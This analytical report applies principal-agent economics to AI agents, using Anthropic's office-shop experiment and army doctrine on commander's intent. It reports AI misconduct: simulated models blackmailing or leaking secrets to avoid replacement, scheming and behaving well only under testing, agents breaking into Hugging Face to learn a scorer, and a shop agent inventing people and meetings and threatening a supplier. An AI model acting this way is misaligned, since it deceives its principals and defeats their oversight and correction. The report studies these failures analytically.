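# Delegation lessons for AI agents from management science and principal–agent economics

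## What delegating work costs, and what an AI agent is

Delegating means giving another party work to do and some authority to decide how to do it. Shareholders delegate to managers, patients to surgeons and generals to battalion commanders. In economics, the party that delegates is the principal and the party that takes on the work is the agent. The agent makes choices that the principal often does not see, so the result can differ from what the principal wanted. Economists, management researchers, armies and courts have long studied how large that difference gets and what it costs to reduce it.

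People have recently started to delegate work to software too. An AI agent is software that plans and uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a goal. It is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Much of the research on delegation assumes that the agent wants money, worries about a career and can be held liable in court. None of this is true of an AI agent, although its provider, the company that trains, runs and sells it, has revenue, a reputation and legal liability to consider. A finding about human agents may therefore apply to AI agents, only to their providers, or to neither.

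### Agency costs

The usual starting point is *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), a paper on the ownership of companies. It defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages another person, the agent, to perform a service and delegates some decision-making authority to them. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. For example, a manager who owns only part of a company will run it in a way that makes it worth less than if they owned all of it.

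Jensen and Meckling call the total cost of this problem "agency costs" and divide it into monitoring, bonding and residual loss. Monitoring is what the principal spends to control the agent's behaviour, through budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as observation. Bonding is what the agent spends to reassure the principal, as when a company's managers hire independent auditors so that lenders will trust the accounts. Residual loss is the value the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would have served the principal best.

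Residual loss remains even when everyone behaves sensibly. At some point another hour of monitoring costs more than it saves, so a principal who tolerates some loss may be managing well.

Economists attribute much of the trouble with delegation to what the principal cannot see, and they distinguish hidden action from hidden information. Suppose a dog owner pays someone to walk the dog for an hour while the owner is at work. The walker's action is hidden because the owner does not know whether the walk lasted an hour or twenty minutes. Hidden action creates moral hazard, the risk that someone whose effort or choices are hidden acts in their own interest at the principal's expense. The walker may also have hidden information, such as having noticed that the dog was limping, which would make a short walk the right decision. A tracker on the dog's collar would show the length of the walk but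 not the reason for it, so a lazy walker could still claim that the dog was limping.

Both gaps exist with AI agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming. Each user instruction set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. A user who reads only the final result has not seen most of those actions and may never have opened the files the agent relied on. This is a problem for the user whether or not AI agents have interests of their own. That question is disputed, and the report returns to it in the case of Claude's office shop.

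### Saying more beforehand or checking more afterwards

Jensen and Meckling's broad notion of monitoring combines two things that a principal does at different times. Specification cost is the time and money the principal spends saying what they want before the work starts. Monitoring cost, in the narrower sense, is the time and money they spend watching the work or checking the result.

Specifying work in advance and checking it afterward are partial substitutes. A principal who can check the work easily can give rough instructions and send it back for changes, while one who cannot check it has more reason to write everything down first.

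*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence that thin instructions lead to worse results. It describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations. Experts in the same occupation compare a model's output with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. In one experiment, the team cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The full prompts produced better results, but someone had to do the work of writing them.

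Knowing the subject makes both activities easier. In the Claude Code data, Anthropic rated each user's expertise at the task, partly by how precisely the user gave directions and what the user asked the AI agent to verify. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. Claude produced these ratings from transcripts, so they are rough, and users who give precise directions may differ from novices in other ways too.

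Instructions and checking can only partly replace each other. No instruction covers every situation, and a checker needs some idea of what good work looks like, which is itself a specification. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists the difficulty of verifying a task's outcome and the possibility of undoing it among the characteristics that should shape how someone delegates the task. A principal can check an email while it is still a draft, but once the AI agent has sent it or deleted a database, checking can only establish the damage. For actions like these, the principal has to set limits or give approval in advance.

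### When delegating a task pays

Suppose a principal could do a task alone in w = 7 hours. Instructing an AI agent takes s = 1 hour, and checking the result takes m = 1 hour. The agent succeeds with probability p = 0.72. If it fails, the principal discards the result and does the task from the beginning. These numbers are illustrative, and p does not describe the success rate of any current AI agent.

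Suppose first that checking catches every failure. The principal's expected time is then

s + m + (1 − p)w = 1 + 1 + 0.28 × 7 = 3.96 hours,

a saving of about 3 hours. More generally, delegation saves time whenever p is greater than (s + m)/w, which is 2/7 here, or about 29%. A long task can be worth delegating even to an unreliable agent. With the same two hours of overhead, a two-hour task never is.

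Checking is rarely perfect, though. Suppose it catches only 80% of failures, and each missed one takes 40 hours to put right later. The AI agent still fails on 28% of jobs. The principal catches the failure on 22.4% of jobs and misses it on 5.6%, or about one in eighteen. Expected time rises to 1 + 1 + 0.224 × 7 + 0.056 × 40 = 5.81 hours, and the saving falls to about 1.2 hours. Missed failures add an average of 2.24 hours per job, more than instructing and checking combined. If each one took more than about 61 hours to put right, the principal would do better to keep the task.

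| What the principal does | Expected hours | Saving (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task alone | 7.00 | – |
| Delegates; checking catches every failure | 3.96 | 3.04 |
| The same, with half an hour more of instruction that raises p to 0.80 | 3.90 | 3.10 |
| Delegates; checking catches 80% of failures, and a missed one costs 40 hours | 5.81 | 1.19 |
| The same, with half an hour more of instruction that raises p to 0.80 | 5.22 | 1.78 |
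| Delegates without checking; each failure costs 40 hours | 12.20 | −5.20 |

The two rows with extra instruction illustrate how specifying and checking substitute for each other. When checking is perfect, the additional half hour of instruction gains the principal under four minutes. When checking is leaky, it gains about 35 minutes, because the instructions prevent failures that checking might have missed.

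Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, made a similar calculation in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* (2026). For a seven-hour task with a 72% chance of success and an hour of evaluation, he calculated an average saving of three hours. He gave no figure for the time spent writing instructions, but the result implies about an hour.

His inputs come from GDPval. The 72% is the share of comparisons in which two versions of GPT-5.2 beat or tied with the human expert, so it counts ties as successes. An hour is also a low estimate for evaluation, since Patwardhan and colleagues measured an average of 109 minutes, which would reduce the saving in the worked example from 3 hours to about 2.2. Experts who graded the same work agreed only 71% of the time, so whether a job has succeeded depends partly on who checks it.

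GDPval's estimate uses the same formula without time for instructions. GPT-5 produced its output about 90 times faster than an expert could, but an expert had to review it, and it beat the human work only 39% of the time. After review and rework, the whole process was 1.12 times faster than an expert working alone. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the process was slower than working alone. The break-even rule predicts this, since 109 minutes of review on a 404-minute task requires a success rate of at least 27%. The estimate leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, as GDPval acknowledges. When experts graded a sample of GPT-5's failures by severity, they judged roughly 3% to be catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. A single average loss per missed failure, like the 40 hours above, doesn't show these differences in severity.

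In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) proposes reporting how large the loss from a missed error can be before a tool is no longer worth using, so that readers can compare it with their own stakes. He applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting finished in 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time, compared with 37.7 minutes and 84.5% for those without GPT-4. Using the AI saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, and few errors in advice to a client can be corrected that quickly.

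The calculation also assumes that the principal knows p. In a small experiment, Lijo had an AI reviewer check short financial briefs, 30% of which he had given a wrong figure. When he told the reviewer the true rate, it caught every error. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment tested one model, with the costs written into its instructions, so it does not show how people behave. Still, a principal who overrates the agent has an incentive to check less, and appears to save time until the errors surface.

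Sometimes it is better not to check an AI agent's work. In the worked example, an hour of checking is no longer worthwhile once the agent fails in fewer than about 4% of jobs. But to be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the principal would need to audit roughly 80 jobs in a row carefully without finding a failure. W. Edwards Deming derived a related rule for factories, which this report discusses with the case of the Fremont car plant.

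The analysis so far assumes that the principal bears every cost, which is often untrue inside an organisation. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who chooses whether to use AI and how hard to check its work, while the employer also suffers if the work is wrong. Its cost formula is close to the one above but has no separate term for instructions. The employee can gain from delegating to the AI with little checking while the employer loses, even when both reason correctly. Small differences in checking skill can also make an employee switch abruptly from doing the work by hand to delegating it, or from checking to not checking. The employee is both the employer's agent and the AI's principal, so the agency problem between employer and employee affects how well the employee supervises the AI.

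A failed delegation can cause harm as well as produce a useless result. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), the principal separately chooses how much authority over tools to grant the AI agent, on a scale from 0 to 4. With too little authority, the agent cannot complete some tasks. With more, the risk of a harmful incident grows with the square of the level, and the principal bears that risk. The square is an assumption, not a measurement, but employers face a similar trade-off when they give a new employee a company credit card.

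### AI agents, their users and their providers

An AI agent can act, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, like running code or sending messages to other agents. A recent example is GPT-6 Astra, which can operate a computer and a browser. OpenAI began releasing it in September 2026. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long jobs earlier models had to keep summarizing their work, and they lost details such as why a repair had failed. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can instead keep notes and search its earlier work, a feature OpenAI introduced as experimental.

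The length of a job can be measured in two ways that give very different numbers. One is how long the AI agent runs. Anthropic found that half the uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code ended within about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026. These figures cover one product, end in early 2026 and include only sessions in which a person took part.

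The other measure is how long the same job would take a person. GDPval's tasks average about seven hours of expert work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In its May 2026 chart, METR put a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An AI agent may take minutes to do a job that would take a person a day, but the time needed to check the work may not shrink.

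In the Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it. Their supervision also changes with experience. According to Anthropic, new users let the AI agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to intervening when something goes wrong, though some may simply have changed the default settings.

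The simplest arrangement has three parties: the user, who is the principal; the AI agent, which does the work; and the provider, which the user contracts with and pays. This fits Jensen and Meckling's definition awkwardly, because the AI agent receives delegated authority but is neither a person nor a party to the contract. Real arrangements often involve more parties. A firm may build its own product on a provider's model and offer it to customers. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI agents can delegate to other AI agents or to people.

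Three features of AI agents affect nearly every lesson from human delegation. AI agents have no pay and no career, so a bonus, a promotion or the threat of dismissal gives them nothing to gain or lose. A principal therefore cannot use the incentive contracts that much of the economic literature studies. The agent's provider does respond to money, but it sells to many users at once and does not supervise any one job.

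AI agents also exist in many identical copies. A user can have several copies attempt the same task and throw away most of the results, which Mollick gives as one reason delegating to AI is cheap. Patwardhan and colleagues did this in one of their tests, where GPT-5 produced four versions and a GPT-5 grader picked the best. Employers can seldom afford to do this with people. But the copies all share the same weaknesses, including any copy the user asks to check the work.

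Finally, AI agents have no legal personality. The law treats certain organisations, such as companies, as if they were individuals, which Jensen and Meckling call a legal fiction, but it does not treat AI agents this way. An agent cannot own money, sign a contract or pay damages, so it cannot offer a bond for its own conduct. Any guarantee has to come from the provider or another company that offers the agent's services, and without one the user bears the loss.

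## Claude's office shop: agency problems that remain without self-interest

For about a month in 2025, an AI agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, to test how well a language model could work for weeks without human intervention. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes the first phase.

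Anthropic told Claudius that it owned a vending machine and that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. If its balance fell below zero, it would go bankrupt. Claudius chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. It could search the web and keep notes. It needed the notes because a full record of the shop would have been too long for the model to take in. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesalers.

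The shop lost money, most steeply on metal cubes. An employee half-jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius sold them at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, although six cans sell online for $15. It kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

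Customers also talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When one employee noted this, Claudius agreed that it was an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

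The oddest episode began on March 31, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee objected, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television cartoon, and promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After customers challenged this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It returned to normal after recording an invented meeting in which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

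Greed and laziness do not explain Claudius's losses. If a human shopkeeper had sold stock below cost and given some of it to regular customers, the owner might have suspected theft or favours to friends. But Claudius could not keep any of the money, gained nothing by giving away a cube and saved itself no effort by failing to look up a price. It also did some things well. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, took up a suggestion to sell special items by pre-order and refused orders for sensitive goods.

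### Added procedures and a supervising AI agent

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers a longer phase in which the shop did much better. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It had a system for tracking customers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could collect payment before placing an order, but it still could not buy anything without asking a person.

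Anthropic also made Claudius follow procedures, such as researching the price and delivery time of a new product before replying to the customer who asked for it. Its prices tended to go up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic lists this among its most effective changes and concludes that it had "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters". In its view, procedures and checklists give an organisation a memory that keeps employees from repeating common mistakes. Such a memory would be especially useful to Claudius, which had gone back to offering discount codes within days of saying it would stop.

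Supervision worked less well. Anthropic installed a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. It could set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report back to it. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But while Seymour Cash denied more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount may give up only part.

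Seymour Cash was careless in other ways. In one message it set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, reported revenue of $2,649.20 so far and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Some nights it and Claudius exchanged messages until morning, drifting from sales into talk of "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suggests that the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model, so the supervisor shared many of the weaknesses it was supposed to correct. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom clothing and other merchandise. It was more successful, which Anthropic credits partly to the clear division of work between it and Claudius.

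These results come from one business with no comparison shop, and Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and staffing together. Customers also grew tired of pressing for discounts. We therefore can't tell from the reports how much of the improvement came from the procedures, but they do give a reason to doubt that a supervisor built on the same model adds much control.

Even the improved shop needed people to correct its mistakes. A product engineer proposed locking in a price for a large purchase of onions in January, and Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound before another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. In a vote on the chief executive's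 name, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had backed one proposal. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to reverse it. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test both versions of the shop, and they too found ways to get things for free.

Andon Labs has since given AI agents larger businesses to run. According to Fortune (2026), the AI agent in charge of a café advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. At a shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay, so the company is responsible for commitments that the AI agent could not honour itself.

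### Honest agents and their mistakes

Standard agency theory assumes that agents are self-interested. Eisenhardt (1989) reviewed the research in *Agency Theory* and judged the theory empirically valid, particularly when combined with other perspectives. But evidence that fits the theory does not establish that self-interest causes agency problems.

Hendry (2002), in *The principal's other problems*, assumes that agents are honest and dutiful rather than self-seeking, and asks what can still go wrong. An honest agent may try to do what the principal wants and fail through incompetence. The principal may also describe the goal badly, so that an agent who pursues it faithfully produces something the principal did not want. Hendry argues that, with one exception, these assumptions lead to essentially the same predictions as the standard theory. He concludes that effects usually blamed on self-seeking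 may come from the agency relationship itself.

An owner who finds that a manager has sold stock below cost can't tell from the accounts whether the manager is dishonest or incompetent. Either way, the owner has reason to limit what the manager can spend, ask for reports and inspect the stock. The cause matters more when the owner tries to fix the problem, because the threat of dismissal might stop a dishonest manager but wouldn't teach an honest one to calculate a margin.

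Several of Claudius's losses look like honest incompetence. Showing it what each item had cost is the kind of fix that helps an agent that is trying to make a profit but lacks information. The invented payment account is hard to explain any other way, since nobody received the money. Badly specified objectives explain less, because Anthropic had told Claudius to make a profit and warned it of bankruptcy, and no reasonable reading of those instructions calls for giving away tungsten.

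Anthropic also suspects that Claude gave discounts and gifts because its training as a helpful assistant had left it far too willing to do what customers asked. It made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. This would also explain why, in the second phase, Claudius became much better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith but remained easy for others to exploit. The explanation is unconfirmed, because Anthropic did not compare Claudius with an otherwise identical model that lacked this training. If it is correct, training gave the agent a disposition that suited its customers better than its principal, and the discounts and gifts came neither from selfishness nor merely from incompetence.

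### Rewards that capture only part of the job

An employer can produce the same kind of mismatch in people through pay. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, observes that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, or pretend to, often neglecting almost everything else. A university that hopes for good teaching but promotes lecturers for their publications should expect them to put publishing ahead of teaching. The lecturers need not be dishonest to do this, because they are following the university's own promotion criteria.

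Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave this problem a mathematical form in 1991. In their multitask model, an agent divides effort between several tasks, and the principal can measure some of them better than others. Take a shop assistant who spends h₁ hours a day selling and h₂ hours checking the stock for spoiled food. (The numbers here are illustrative.) Suppose that the day's work is worth

V = 100 × √(h₁ × h₂) dollars

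to the owner, before wages. The till records sales, but the owner cannot observe how carefully the assistant checks the food. On a flat wage, the assistant is content to work six hours and to divide them as the owner asks. Three hours on each task are worth $300.

Now the owner adds a bonus for sales. Both tasks are equally tiring and only selling earns a bonus, so the assistant stays for eight hours and spends all of them selling. With h₂ at zero, V is also zero, because a shop full of spoiled food is worth nothing to this owner. The assistant would willingly divide the day only if another hour on either task paid the same. Since the owner can't pay for careful checking, the best bonus for selling is also zero. If the owner could measure both tasks and reward them equally, the assistant would work four hours on each, producing $400 before the bonus.

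The result depends on both tasks being indispensable. If spoiled food cost the owner only a little, a modest sales bonus could still be worthwhile. But the model explains why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure part of the work. A strong incentive for that part draws effort away from the rest.

An AI agent earns no bonus, but its provider may train it with reinforcement learning, which scores its behaviour and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic suggests that a provider might eventually train shopkeeping models by rewarding sound business decisions. The provider would then face the same problem as an owner setting a bonus, because some parts of the job are harder to measure than others. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) describes an AI agent that runs an online business and makes a profit by ethically dubious means, because profit is easy to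 measure and ethical conduct is not. Kolt also cites experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which more capable agents often scored higher on a flawed measure while doing worse at what the designers wanted. The economists' remedy of a flat wage does not carry over directly, since a model learns nothing from reinforcement learning without a reward. The provider has to measure more of the job or train less heavily on the part it can measure.

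Something similar may have happened in the office shop without any further training. Seymour Cash's rules covered prices, margins and sales at a loss. Discounts fell, while refunds and store credits rose. Anthropic did not establish that the rules caused the shift, and a generally lenient agent could have given customers whatever concessions were still available.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield trace such failures to a more general cause in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what to do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation and listing them all would be impractical. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the reward a designer gives an AI system is incomplete too, because the designer inevitably leaves something out when trying to describe what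 they want in every circumstance. An AI system that pursues the reward as written may then cause harm in situations the designer left out.

People manage with incomplete contracts because law, custom and shared culture fill many of the gaps. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the worker understands that breaking it is not part of the job. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Adding a penalty for broken vases would still leave every other unmentioned object unprotected. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building AI that can fill gaps as people do, by drawing on the rules and expectations around the contract.

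As Kolt notes, this argument predates today's AI agents. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about law and custom. Claudius refused harmful orders that its shopkeeping instructions did not mention, and Seymour Cash cancelled the onion contract as soon as someone named the law. Cash seems to have had trouble thinking of the law when it applied. A principal can help by adding a check to the procedure, as Anthropic did for prices, but only for gaps that someone has noticed.

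### Competence, motive and the limits of the models

Whether agency theory fits AI agents depends partly on whether they have interests of their own. Kolt thinks the usual remedies often address the wrong problem. The problem with human agents is typically motivation, as when a chief executive puts personal gain before the shareholders, but with AI agents it is often competence, especially on tasks unlike any in their training. Giving an AI customer service agent a share of the profits wouldn't stop it from getting the company's policy wrong. Kolt also cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who notes that a programmer could make an AI agent care about resources of its own so that payment would motivate it, but this would create the very conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

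In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) defend the full economic framework. They argue that it applies whenever the agent has information that the principal lacks and the two have different goals. They focus mainly on systems like the second office shop, where one AI agent delegates to others, but they apply the argument to human principals as well.

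Rauba and colleagues make a strong case for the first condition. Each agent works from its own limited stock of text, which the principal doesn't automatically see. Nobody can reliably read an agent's intentions from the numbers that make up the model. The agent's account of its reasoning may be incomplete or may not match how it reached its decision. They also answer the objection that better technology could give a supervisor access to everything. Even then, reading it all would take so much effort that it would defeat the purpose of delegating.

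The second condition is harder to establish. Rauba and colleagues cite evidence of scheming, in which an AI agent covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with its principal's. They regard scheming as a rational response to poor monitoring and classify it using agency theory. An agent that secretly acts against its principal is a case of moral hazard. If it behaves well in testing so that people will trust it with more freedom later, it is hiding what type of agent it is, which economists call adverse selection.

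Part of their evidence comes from simulations that Lynch and colleagues ran in 2025, in which models faced replacement or a conflict over goals. In at least some cases, models from every developer tested resorted to acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets to competitors when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The experiments show that models can act against a principal, but not how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work, because the experimenters built the conflict into the scenario. It is also unclear whether the models valued survival in itself or resisted replacement because an agent that is switched off cannot finish its task. Kolt, considering similar studies, describes the evidence that current AI agents pursue self-interest as "limited (though growing)".

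A real incident is also hard to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. METR judged the following month that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Agents interested in their score are more like Kerr's lecturers than an embezzling manager.

The two sides agree more on the problem than on how to fix it. Kolt accepts that an AI agent can fail to serve its user without being selfish, and points out that for-profit companies develop the most advanced agents. Claudius may be an example of goals diverging without self-interest, if Anthropic is right about its training. Rauba and colleagues distinguish rules that limit the possible outcomes from rules that reward or penalise the agent. This distinction matters in practice because rewards and penalties depend on the agent wanting something, while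 limits work whatever its motives are. For example, Claudius could not buy stock without consulting a person, which would have restrained a dishonest or incompetent agent as well as an overgenerous one.

Rewards, however, work only if the agent wants them, as an example from the same paper shows. A mine yields a find worth either $2,000 or $500. Hard work by the miner raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds, but the mine's owner cannot observe the effort. Without a bonus the miner slacks, and the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile to a miner who wants the money, and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433. Rauba and colleagues reply that developers train AI agents to maximise an objective, so the agents may fit the economists' model of a rational agent better than people do. That gives a principal little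 help in deciding what to offer an agent that is already at work. They leave the design of such incentives to future research, and concede that the notion of a contract with an AI agent is poorly defined.

A more basic doubt is whether the economic models are much use for understanding AI. Most of them assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, but not which one it took. The mine owner knows that the miner can either work or slack, whereas Anthropic had not foreseen an attempt to trade onion futures. Economists have built some models in which the principal is unaware of an option, but the harm in them tends to follow directly from that assumption, so they can't be used to estimate how likely an AI agent is to find such an option. The models also seldom pair a principal with a more capable agent, usually assume that a court will enforce the contract, and can produce very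 different results when their assumptions change slightly.

This is a reason to be careful with predictions about AI, such as how much value AI agents will divert from their principals, but not a reason to give up the approach. AI agents earn no wage, for instance, but an economic model could replace money with computing power or anything else the agent pursued. Researchers would first need to find out whether the agent pursues any such thing. Until then, the concepts of hidden action and hidden information are more useful for AI agents than the formulas for optimal pay.

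Sorted by what happens when an AI agent takes the human agent's place, the classical problems look like this:

| | Problem | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishes | Taking the principal's money or enjoying perks | The agent has no property and no use for luxuries |
| Vanishes | Slacking to save effort | The agent gains no leisure, though it may still leave work unfinished |
| Vanishes | Paying the agent extra to bear risk | The agent has no income that a bad result could reduce |
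| Remains | Hidden action and hidden information | The principal sees few of the steps and cannot rely on the agent's account of them |
| Remains | Honest incompetence | Better tools and procedures help; threats and bonuses do not |
| Remains | Incomplete instructions | The agent knows many laws and customs but may not apply them in time |
| Remains | Measured work crowding out unmeasured work | The distortion can enter through training or through the targets a user sets |
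| New | Dispositions that the principal did not choose | The provider's training may favour whoever is making a request over the principal |
| New | A supervisor with the same weaknesses as the worker | Two agents built on one model can approve each other's mistakes |
| New | Invented facts that benefit nobody | Looking for a motive will not uncover them |
| Unsettled | Goals of the agent's own, such as avoiding replacement | Simulations have produced such behaviour; how common it is in ordinary work is unknown |

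## Four US Army battalions: giving the purpose of an order as well as the task

Lawrence Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000) describes an experiment on how officers act when their orders no longer fit the situation. Sixteen company commanders took part, four from each of four active-duty US Army battalions. Two of the battalions were armoured, one was mechanised infantry and one was cavalry.

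Each battalion commander received an order from brigade headquarters, the next level up, to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to turn it into an order for their companies. This order included a statement of the commander's intent, which briefly described the operation's purpose and desired end state to guide subordinates if the plan no longer fit the situation. The company commanders then spent a week writing their own orders and presented them to the battalion commander. They believed the exercise was only practice in writing orders.

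An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their task but could still achieve the battalion commander's ultimate aim. In the other, they had completed it easily and had to decide what to do next. The intent statement contained enough information to guide them in both cases. The battalion commanders said how they expected their company commanders to respond, and later compared the actual responses with those expectations.

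This produced 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of them, or 53%. Shattuck was stricter, noting that in three of the 17, the company commander had misread the information and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In three more, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, the figure is 11 of 32, or 34%.

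The successful company commanders first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The unsuccessful commanders generally did not refer to the statement. One wanted to reposition his unit when there was too little time to do so, which would have exposed its flank to attack. A few would not act without more information. Some stuck to their assigned mission even though a major event nearby threatened the larger goals of the operation. In some cases a battalion commander and a company commander disagreed about what a standard military term meant.

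The company commanders had worked for their battalion commander for between one week and 21 months. Shattuck found no link between length of service and success, although with only sixteen people he could have missed a modest effect.

### Orders that leave the method open

The US Army took the idea of commander's intent from Germany. After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, reformers realized that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, believed that no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted orders to state the main objective and specific missions but leave tactical details to subordinates. This approach, *Auftragstaktik* or "mission tactics", entered German regulations in 1888.

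In *Commander's Intent* (1995), Patterson traces the American version to officers who studied the German army in the late 19th century. Stating the commander's intentions has been part of US doctrine since 1905, although Shattuck dates the formal term "commander's intent" to 1982. At first, commanders were supposed to tell few people much about their intentions. Eben Swift, the officer who introduced the concept to the US Army, wrote in 1906 that only the staff needed to know what the commander intended to do later.

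The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a manual on how commanders should direct their forces, defines commander's intent as a concise statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. This statement should help subordinates achieve the results the commander wants "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned". An Australian definition, which *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) quotes in a discussion of military robots, also includes the method.

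Intent is one part of the US Army's approach to command, which it calls mission command. Commanders issue mission orders, which state the result they want and leave the method to the subordinate. Subordinates have a duty of disciplined initiative. They follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation, then act to achieve the commander's intent and report what has changed. If there is time, they should contact the commander before acting. If they are unsure whether to wait, they should act, provided they can stay within the intent.

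The manual treats competence, mutual trust and shared understanding as preconditions, which the Army tries to create through training, common doctrine and shared experience. Trust has to be mutual because subordinates who doubt that their commander will support them have good reason to wait for orders. Shattuck complained that the Army's 1993 manual adopted the intent statement but left out the trust and personal knowledge of subordinates on which the German system depended. In Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), a collection of research papers, Colonel Bernd Horn warns that mission command may not suit inexperienced subordinates or an immediate crisis.

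Giving subordinates more freedom can also make their work harder to coordinate. In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, General Moshe Dayan gave unit commanders a target and a route, told them to reach the Suez Canal within 48 hours and discouraged them from asking for more troops or vehicles. Shattuck recounts that a brigade once watched while two others fought for an objective. The US Army varies the amount of detail in its orders with the task. The landing phase of an air assault needs precise timing, while the plan for manoeuvring on the ground afterwards can be looser.

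### One expected answer or a range of acceptable ones

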